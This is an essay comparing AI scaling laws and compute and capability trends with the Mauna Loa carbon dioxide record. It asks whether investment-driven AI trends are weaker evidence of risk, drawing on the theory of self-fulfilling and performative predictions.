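# AI Scaling Laws as Self-Fulfilling Predictions: What a Trend Built by Investment Shows About Risk

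## The carbon dioxide record and AI scaling laws

An AI scaling law is a fitted relation between the resources used to train an AI model and the size of the trained model's errors. People who worry about AI cite the trend towards more computing power and more capable models as a warning, much as climate scientists cite the rising concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. But AI developers use the same scaling laws that the warnings rest on to decide how large a model to build next, and each round of building extends the trend, so their expectations help to create it. This raises the questions of whether such a trend is weaker evidence of danger than the carbon dioxide record, and whether it is evidence that developers chose to speed AI up.

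### The Keeling curve

In the first half of the twentieth century, some scientists suspected that burning coal and oil was adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, but the few measurements they had were inconsistent. After a 1954 conference in Stockholm, Scandinavian institutions set up 15 measuring stations, but the readings swung from day to day because a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep could change them. One expert thought it "almost hopeless" to estimate the atmosphere's total from these readings, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024).

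Charles David Keeling, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, got better results by being careful about his instruments and where he sampled. He built a precise gas gauge and sampled air day and night on the California coast, in the rain forests of the Olympic peninsula and in the mountains of Arizona. Every afternoon, almost everywhere, he measured about 310 parts per million (ppm), meaning 310 molecules of carbon dioxide per million molecules of air. The Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve* explains that turbulence mixes the air in the afternoon, so those samples represented a large part of the Northern Hemisphere. At night he was mostly measuring the respiration of nearby plants and soils.

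The International Geophysical Year, an international research programme in 1957 and 1958, then paid for infrared gas analysers that could record continuously. Keeling, by now at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, placed one on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano surrounded by thousands of miles of clean ocean. It registered 313 ppm on 29 March 1958. The level rose until May, fell until October and then rose again, which surprised him. The cycle came from northern plants, which take up carbon dioxide in the growing season and release it in winter. There was also a steady increase underlying the cycle. Keeling reported it in 1960, from two full years of Antarctic data, and the rate was about what one would expect if the oceans were not absorbing most industrial emissions.

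The increase has not stopped. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports that Scripps measured 432.00 ppm for May 2026, the year's seasonal peak. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which has taken its own measurements since 1974, got 432.3 ppm. EcoPortal's *La NOAA registra un récord en el ritmo de crecimiento del CO₂ atmosférico* (2026) gives the latest monthly average, for October 2026, as 426.69 ppm. That is more than a third above Keeling's first reading, even though October falls near the low point of the seasonal cycle.

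The curve persuaded people partly because it was hard to explain away. Keeling traced stray spikes to volcanic vents on Mauna Loa and to machinery in Antarctica, and kept them out of his baseline. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* explains that the monthly averages still use only hours when clean "background" air prevails. Two institutions with separate instruments get nearly the same results. The rise is also easy to see. The American Institute of Physics, in its history of greenhouse science, calls the curve the "primary icon of the greenhouse effect" for both scientists and the public.

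Still, the curve established only what the historian Spencer Weart, quoted by the journalist Kieran Mulvaney, called "the possibility of global warming". In 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg still wrote that carbon dioxide might bring two degrees of warming over 400 years, hardly a catastrophe. Opinion changed when other kinds of evidence came in. Bubbles of ancient air in Antarctic ice showed that carbon dioxide had ranged between 180 and 280 ppm, while the atmosphere by then had reached 350. The ice also preserved a record of past temperature, and researchers calculated from the two records that a doubling of carbon dioxide had gone with about three degrees of warming. Computer models of the climate that did not use the ice data had already given the same figure.

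### Training, compute and loss

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch, software adjusts the numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Later stages turn the resulting "base model" into a usable product. The most important here is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks.

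Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a single leading run costs about $500 million.

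Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Each token contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it as the next token, and the loss is the average over the whole text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. If the probability were one half, the loss would be about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a scale that is perhaps easier to picture. The first model has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time, and the second has a perplexity of 2.

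The test text has to be new to the model, or a good score might only reflect memory. OpenAI tests on its internal code because it knows the code has never been public. However, scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which by itself makes their loss per token look lower.

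A scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to training compute, model size or the amount of data. The relationship is regular enough that a developer can train several small models, draw the curve through their losses, and estimate the loss of a model with a hundred times the compute before paying to train it. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood recorded remarks by OpenAI staff, who named predictable loss as a defining feature of the whole GPT series, along with the observation that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways they called "mysterious". By their convention, each new whole number in the series, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, stood for a hundredfold increase in scale.

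A scaling law relates an amount of compute to a level of loss, but it does not specify when, or whether, anyone will buy that compute.

### How the trends became warnings

The dates come from the compute trend, which is the yearly growth in training compute, and the capability trend, which is the yearly change in what the best models can do. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale".

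The best-known picture of the capability trend is a graph from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR's staff estimate how long each task in a set takes a human expert, have AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve for each agent that relates task length to the chance of success. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, such as half the time. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times story, describes the graph as an industry-wide obsession and compares it to the chart behind Moore's law, the long-running doubling of components on a computer chip.

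The graph becomes a warning when someone extends the trend line. Bengio and colleagues started from a doubling time of about seven months and projected that, if the trend held, AI agents would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. Later estimates are steeper. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* has horizons growing tenfold a year, a doubling time of under four months. It projects horizons of around six months of human work by early 2028, then AI research that speeds itself up, then broadly human-level systems and, soon after, systems beyond human level. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the current point, because single estimates have wide error bars and hardly matter if the exponential continues. Climate scientists made much the same argument about the Mauna Loa record, in which no single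 year's reading was alarming.

Loss itself has recently been proposed as a warning sign. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test text. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a model at that level gives the correct next token a typical probability of about one half. He proposes limits that developers would agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to his data and found that the loss fell by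 about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

Inferring a danger from such a curve is less certain than it was for carbon dioxide. Keeling's successors could use the physics of heat-trapping gases to predict temperature from concentration. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting a particular ability from loss, and Pachocki says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Pretraining loss also leaves out what reinforcement learning adds later. Time horizons include it, but they are measured on a limited set of tasks, mostly in software.

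### Where the two records differ

Human activity drives both the carbon dioxide trend and the AI scaling trend. The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* attributes the long-term rise in carbon dioxide to human-caused emissions, and people build AI models. The two trends differ in how people use the curves.

Power companies burn coal to produce electricity, and carbon dioxide is a waste product. Their engineers use relations between inputs and outputs, such as the tonnes of coal needed per megawatt-hour, but a reading of 427 ppm in the carbon dioxide record gives them no reason to burn more. If the reading affects them at all, it does so through regulators and customers who want them to burn less. For AI developers, by contrast, lower loss is the aim of pretraining, and they can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute and data they need to reach a given loss. In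 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be, and also considers it as a gauge for deciding when developers should hold back.

The Keeling curve corresponds to the compute trend or the capability trend, since each is a series of dated measurements. A scaling law is closer to the chemistry of combustion, which determines how much carbon dioxide a tonne of coal gives off but not how much coal people burn. Climate change therefore involves fixed relations too, but no one studies them in order to produce more carbon dioxide, or raises money by promising more of it. AI companies, by contrast, have announced data-centre investments of more than $100 billion "in expectation of future gains" (Bengio and colleagues).

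After Congress cut science budgets, the Mauna Loa programme ran short of money, and its analyser broke down in spring 1964, leaving a gap in Keeling's graph. Carbon dioxide kept rising during the gap because its level did not depend on whether anyone measured it. A loss of funding for training runs, by contrast, would change the AI trend itself. Bengio and colleagues expect the growth of training compute to slow substantially without continued investment.

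### Two readings of the difference

On one reading, this makes the AI trend weaker evidence of risk. Someone might argue that capabilities have followed a steady line for years and will therefore reach a dangerous level by some date. But if the line is steady because developers believed in it, budgeted for it and worked to stay on it, its steadiness reflects their plans at least as much as any tendency that would persist without them. Commentators may also count the same thing twice, when investors fund the progress they expect and commentators then cite that progress as independent confirmation of the expectation. The carbon dioxide record differs because the instrument on Mauna Loa would have registered 313 ppm whatever Keeling believed about the greenhouse effect.

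The trend's dependence on investment can also be read as stronger evidence of a choice to accelerate. A company that burns coal for electricity raises the carbon dioxide level as a side effect, perhaps knowingly, whereas a developer that uses a scaling law to estimate what ten times the compute would achieve, and then buys that compute, extends the trend on purpose. On this view, each new point on the compute curve reflects a decision by someone who had a fair idea of what would follow.

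These readings concern different claims, so both could be right. The claim about risk is a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do and how likely they are to cause serious harm. The claim about acceleration is a judgement of developers' conduct, which depends on what they knew and what else they could have done. When a firm hits its own sales target every year, we learn a good deal about how hard it was trying but little about what demand would have been without its efforts.

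Both could also be wrong. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whatever motives and expectations produced it, so a trend that people made on purpose may still be good evidence of what is coming. And developers who follow a recipe may not be choosing to go faster in a way that deserves blame, if competitors would have followed it anyway and no slower course was available.

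## What a scaling law fixes and what it leaves to choice

Developers had different amounts of choice over the scaling law itself, the growth of compute from year to year, and the practical value of lower loss. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes these in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He finds AI progress impressive per year but poor per unit of resources, and thinks its effects on the world may grow much faster than the technical measures do.

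### The power law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Jared Kaplan led the work with Sam McCandlish. They plotted loss against model size, data and compute, and each time they found a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. For compute, the relation is

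L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The formula assumes that the developer has enough text and spends the compute on a model of the best size. C₀ is a constant of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, the amount of compute at which the formula gives a loss of 1. The exponent, 0.050, sets how steeply the loss falls. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.050), or about 0.966, a drop of 3.4%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by 21%.

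Kaplan and colleagues point out that C₀ has no fundamental meaning, because it depends on the vocabulary and on how software splits text into tokens. A buyer cares more about the exponent, which gives the percentage improvement from the next purchase. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of bending at the top, though Kaplan and colleagues note that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

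With the number of parameters held fixed, the ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. This is a large part of why builders can use the law as a recipe. They can choose the size of the model and the amount of text, and worry much less about the rest of the design.

### Dividing a budget between size and text

The 2020 formula takes for granted that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. The total is roughly

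C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the budget, a developer following their advice would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

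Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice after training more than 400 models. They described the loss by

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A, B, α and β are positive constants that the researchers fit to the results of their runs.

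A fixed compute budget fixes the product of model size (N) and amount of training text (D), so a developer who reduces the penalty for limited size increases the penalty for limited text, and vice versa. The best split minimizes the sum of the two penalties. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways, with similar results, and found that size and text should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the budget, a developer should therefore train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

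Hoffmann and colleagues trace their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change after each batch. Developers usually lower it during a run, and a model reaches its best loss if the decrease ends when the training text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so a loss measured partway through a run was worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the 2022 study.

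Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule directly by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. This was only one comparison at large scale, as the researchers acknowledge, but they made their prediction before they had the result.

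Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, putting D = 20N into the compute formula C = 6ND gives C = 120N². With a budget of 10^24 FLOP, a developer following the rule would train a model of about 91 billion parameters (the square root of 10^24 / 120) on about 1.8 trillion tokens. This size falls between the Chinchilla paper's projections of 67 billion parameters for 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP and 175 billion for 3.85 × 10^24. A budget of 10^25 FLOP gives 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens.

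### What later fits changed

Some of the 2020 and 2022 numbers were less exact than they looked. Using one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of their data, found the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. This casts doubt on the precision of the fit, but much less on the broad advice to train on more text.

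The ratio of 20 is also meant only to give the lowest loss from one training run. A developer who expects many customers may prefer a smaller model with more training, because each use costs less.

The general form of the scaling law has lasted better than its specific numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes the law for compute as a floor plus a power law. It reports that the slope can differ between experimental settings, and calls the result "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem. An exponent of 0.050 can therefore illustrate how the law works, but it isn't reliable enough for planning a 2026 training run.

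### Putting the law on a calendar

We can't get dates from a scaling law without assuming how spending will change. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows about fivefold a year. With the 2020 exponent, that growth multiplies the loss by 5^(−0.050), or 0.923, each year, a fall of about 8%. If developers spent less and compute grew by only the square root of five, about 2.24-fold a year, the loss would fall by about 4% a year. Halving the loss would take nearly nine years on the faster path and about 17 on the slower one. If compute stopped growing, the loss would never halve without better methods. The exponent is the same in every case, so the dates differ only because of spending.

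The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's test text has fallen unevenly over time. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz observes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). By November 2026 it had dropped to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

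One explanation for the flat years, which a LessWrong user proposes in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. The user argues that the company then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and drew on computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. The user calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and does not claim to have shown it. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that the test set is small, and adds that a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted the comparison.

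A rough calculation suggests that compute alone did not cause the recent drop. For 2026, Cotra and Denain found a fall of 0.156 a year from a level of around 0.90, or about 17% a year. If the 2020 exponent applied to OpenAI's code, compute would have to grow more than fortyfold a year to produce that fall by itself. The exponent for that code could well be different, and outsiders cannot work it out because OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, not compute. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for "the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis". Without that plot, a bend in the line could mean more compute, better methods or both.

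### The scaling paradox

Ord's paradox comes from solving the 2020 formula for compute. Loss falls with the 0.050 (one-twentieth) power of compute, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. On the original chart, compute had to rise a millionfold to bring the loss from 6 to 3. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its compute requirements grew this fast, and Ord concludes that the laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

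GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. Ord remarks that people in most fields would certainly hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. Under the 2020 exponent, each jump would have lowered the loss by about 19%.

An investor can read the scaling law as a promise of predictable improvement for as long as somebody pays, while a sceptic can read the same exponent as a warning that each equal step costs many times more than the one before. Ord thinks that early believers such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were impressed because there was so much room to increase spending. A large company could still afford a run thousands of times larger than any in history, and these believers expected the benefits to be worth the cost.

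I think the paradox is real but that the word "poor" depends heavily on the unit.

Halving the loss from 6 to 3 reduces perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model equally uncertain, from about 403 to about 20. Neither measure captures usefulness, so we cannot tell from the exponent alone whether a millionfold increase in compute is worthwhile.

A floor on the loss makes a curve flatten faster than a power law would. Ord notes this flattening in the Chinchilla curve and takes it as even worse scaling, but the floor could explain it. If a model has a loss of 2 and the floor is 1.5, removing half of the avoidable error lowers the loss to 1.75, a drop of only 12.5%, because most of the original loss was unavoidable. Nobody knows where the floor lies for the text that developers use today, and Pachocki names this as one of the difficulties with his proposed limits,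 according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

### What money cannot change and research can

For a given training method and body of text, developers have to discover the exponent and the floor by experiment. Spending more moves them along the curve without changing it, but research can shift the curve. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, C₀ in the 2020 formula falls to a third, and the loss at any budget falls by about 5%.

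In early 2025 Ord cited Epoch AI's estimates that compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed to about a third each year. Together these equal a twelvefold yearly increase in compute, which lowers the loss by about 12% a year under the 2020 exponent, compared with 7% from compute growth alone. Ord objects that better algorithms don't change the slope. Halving the loss still takes a millionfold increase in compute, though the starting point requires less compute.

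That is too strict if some methods work better at larger scale, because the exponent, though fixed for each method, can then change when the field adopts a new one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the saving grew steadily between those points, it would raise an exponent of 0.050 to about 0.056, and halving the loss would take about 260,000 times the compute instead of a million.

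Recent disclosures suggest that research now matters more than the size of any single run. According to 机器之心, McCandlish, now at Anthropic, revealed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them far less. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may have used more. Still, Kaplan argues that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run.

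Progress still depends on spending. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. A forecast that counts only the operations in the final training run will miss much of what developers spent money on.

### What lower loss is worth

The value of lower loss is a separate matter again, and Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models shows how loosely the two can be connected. He set their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 both report the figures:

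| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that a given loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do, and that later training can take it well beyond that minimum.

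A faster fall in loss also does not reliably bring an equal speedup in capability. OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than before, but METR did not find an equally large acceleration in the capability index.

Ord points out that revenue may rise much faster than the technical measures, for instance if a slightly more reliable model can take over a whole job where its predecessor could only help. If revenue rose faster than costs, a few companies would have reason to invest as much as they could. Developers cannot tell from a scaling law whether this will happen, so those who buy the next hundredfold increase in compute have to rely on their own expectations.

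## What makes a prediction self-fulfilling

People who fund AI development act on what they expect, and their spending affects how fast AI improves. A forecast of AI progress can therefore influence whether it comes true, unlike a forecast of an eclipse. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have studied such predictions for about a century. Their work helps distinguish a scaling law from a forecast of how fast compute will grow.

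### A sound bank and a rumour

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defined such a prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief come true. He illustrated this with an imaginary American bank in 1932. The bank was solvent, but a rumour spread that it was not. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings, the queues frightened more depositors, and the bank failed within two days. A bank lends out much of the money it takes in, so it cannot repay everyone at once even when its loans are good. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not alter the comet's orbit.

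The belief has to be false at the start because the problem is that people later conclude it was true all along. Whoever spread the rumour can cite the ruined bank as proof, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". He was mostly interested in racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. With the unions and many other jobs closed to them, thousands of Black workers did take strikebreaking work, and the unionists then cited this as a reason for keeping them out. To find out whether the exclusion caused the strikebreaking or the reverse, Merton looked at industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers, and found that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared there.

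Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for using the term. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must miss this and think their belief only reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they all know this is the reason, so he counts it as a convention rather than a prophecy. He also drops the requirement that the belief be false at the start. It can be arbitrary, because sometimes there is no fact for it to match until people act. This is often true of AI spending, where nobody can say whether next year's growth forecast is true before companies have set their budgets.

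The bank run is a weaker example of a self-fulfilling prediction than its fame suggests. In the studies Biggs reviewed, runs forced sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but there was little evidence that runs often ruined solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for the imaginary bank, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic. Solvent banks could hold out because large depositors knew more about their finances and kept their money in.

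Belief can still make a false claim partly true for a time. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days, supposedly from trading postal coupons between countries, which he never attempted. He paid early investors with the deposits of later ones. The sums invested quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people invested in July, shortly before the scheme collapsed. Biggs also describes an online experiment in which researchers showed visitors a set of songs with the popularity rankings reversed. Visitors downloaded more of the songs that had been least popular, but the very best songs gradually rose back up the rankings.

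### Predictions that change their own chances

A prediction can also be self-defeating, meaning that publishing it makes it less likely to come true. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes a 1963 example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in the price. Growers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise. A warning that AI will become dangerous once its loss falls below a certain level would also be self-defeating if developers responded by agreeing to stay above that level.

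Buck called a prediction reflexive if publishing it changed whether it came true. He also required that people form beliefs because of the publication and act on them, and that something about the publication or its effects be abnormal or unexpected. The last requirement might rule out many forecasts of AI progress, since a company that publishes one may well expect investors to respond.

A simpler definition by George Romanos became standard among philosophers. He calls a prediction reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps make it come true or false. Harel thinks this definition is too broad. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper stories about scientific papers will appear. Editors report the prediction because the scientist is well known, without believing or even understanding it, and their stories bring the total up to the predicted number. The prediction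 caused itself to come true, but nobody acted because they believed it. By the same reasoning, an investor who funds an AI company only because its founder is famous is not helping to fulfil a scaling forecast, even if the forecast made the founder famous.

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls a prediction "weakly" self-fulfilling if publishing it raises the probability of the event, and "strongly" self-fulfilling if publishing it turns a false prediction into a true one. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. If an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 more people turn out for him, and his chance rises above 99.9%. This makes the announcement weakly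 self-fulfilling, although Smith could still win. A forecast of AI progress could hardly be more than weakly self-fulfilling, because the result also depends on engineering and luck.

The outcome of a self-fulfilling prediction can be poor evidence for the theory behind it. If an economist's published forecast would bring down a bank whether or not the underlying theory was right, the bank's collapse is not evidence for or against the theory. When a prediction has a weaker effect on its outcome, the strength of the evidence depends on who reacts and how. Kopec considers three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X favours the theory by 3 to 1. If she announces the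 prediction and this persuades B to vote for X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the win favours the theory by only 2 to 1. With other reactions to the announcement, the ratio rises to 4 to 1 or falls to 3 to 4, in which case X's win counts against the theory.

### Whether a public forecast can be right

If a forecaster adjusts a prediction to allow for how people will react to it, publishing the adjusted number will provoke another reaction, and so on without end. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong.

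Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast often exists after all, and Herbert Simon reached a similar result for election polls in the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes their argument as

p = R(P)

where P is the published forecast, p is the actual result and R describes how people react. A correct forecast is a value of P for which p comes out the same. There must be at least one if the result stays within fixed limits and a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

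In an invented wheat market, growers plant more when they expect a high price, so if they believe an economist's forecast of P dollars, the actual price is 9 − 0.5P dollars. If the economist forecasts $4, growers plant little and the price is $7. If the forecast is $8, they plant more and the price is $5. But a forecast of $6 produces a price of $6, so growers who believed it have no reason to regret how much they planted.

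If people's reactions to forecasts aren't smooth, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that growers abandon wheat at any forecast below $5, which raises the price to $9, and all plant it at $5 or above, which lowers the price to $3. Every forecast is then wrong. Perdomo addresses this by letting the forecaster choose at random between numbers. An economist who announced $4.99 a third of the time and $5 otherwise would see an average price of $5, almost exactly the average forecast, although each announcement would miss by $2 or more. He proves that learning methods can efficiently find forecasts that pass such tests of average accuracy, however people react, as long as outcomes stay within limits, but also that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

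Finding the right number is harder than proving that it exists. The forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, and Palacio-Vera notes that forecasters may therefore never find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

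Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct even if no correct private one was possible, because the announcement determines what people will do. AI developers who raise their spending because they expect rivals to raise theirs behave like trackers, while an investor who leaves the field because it looks crowded is a hermit.

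### Performative prediction

Computer scientists took up the same problem because companies use predictive software to make decisions about people. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that judges an applicant likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the software on the new outcomes, but the retrained version changes the outcomes again. If this process settles, it reaches what they call a performatively stable point, where the prediction is the best available for the outcomes it helps produce.

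They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads when the forecast is 50%, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 60% makes the true chance 62%. Revising the forecast to 62% makes it 62.4%, and further revisions approach 62.5%, where the forecast matches the true chance. In general, if the chance of heads exceeds one half by μ when the forecast is 50%, and the strength of the reaction is ε, the stable forecast exceeds one half by μ/(1 − ε).

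Perdomo and colleagues point out that the stable forecast need not have the smallest error. In this example, the forecaster would have a slightly smaller average squared error by announcing 66.7%. The true chance would be only 63.3%, so the forecast would be too high, but the coin would be more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call fitting a forecast to the outcome learning, and changing the outcome to make it easier to predict steering. The head of an AI company is learning when they publish an accurate forecast that takes investors' reactions into account, and steering when they exaggerate to attract the money.

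Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if small changes in the model cause only limited changes in outcomes and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex. If any of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge.

### Formulas and promises that people act on

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had earlier applied the word "performative" to economic models, in work on the market for options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price). *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) sets out his three grades. Performativity is generic if people merely use a model, effective if using it changes their behaviour, and Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if using it makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie's example of Barnesian performativity was the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for option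 prices. Traders used the formula to decide which options were cheap or expensive, and their trading moved prices towards it.

MacKenzie also described counterperformativity, in which using a model makes it less true. In the 1980s many large investors bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from option theory that required them to sell as prices fell. During the crash of October 1987 their selling added to the fall, and MacKenzie argued that it helped produce price movements that were almost impossible under the theory. Option prices have fitted the original formula less well since then.

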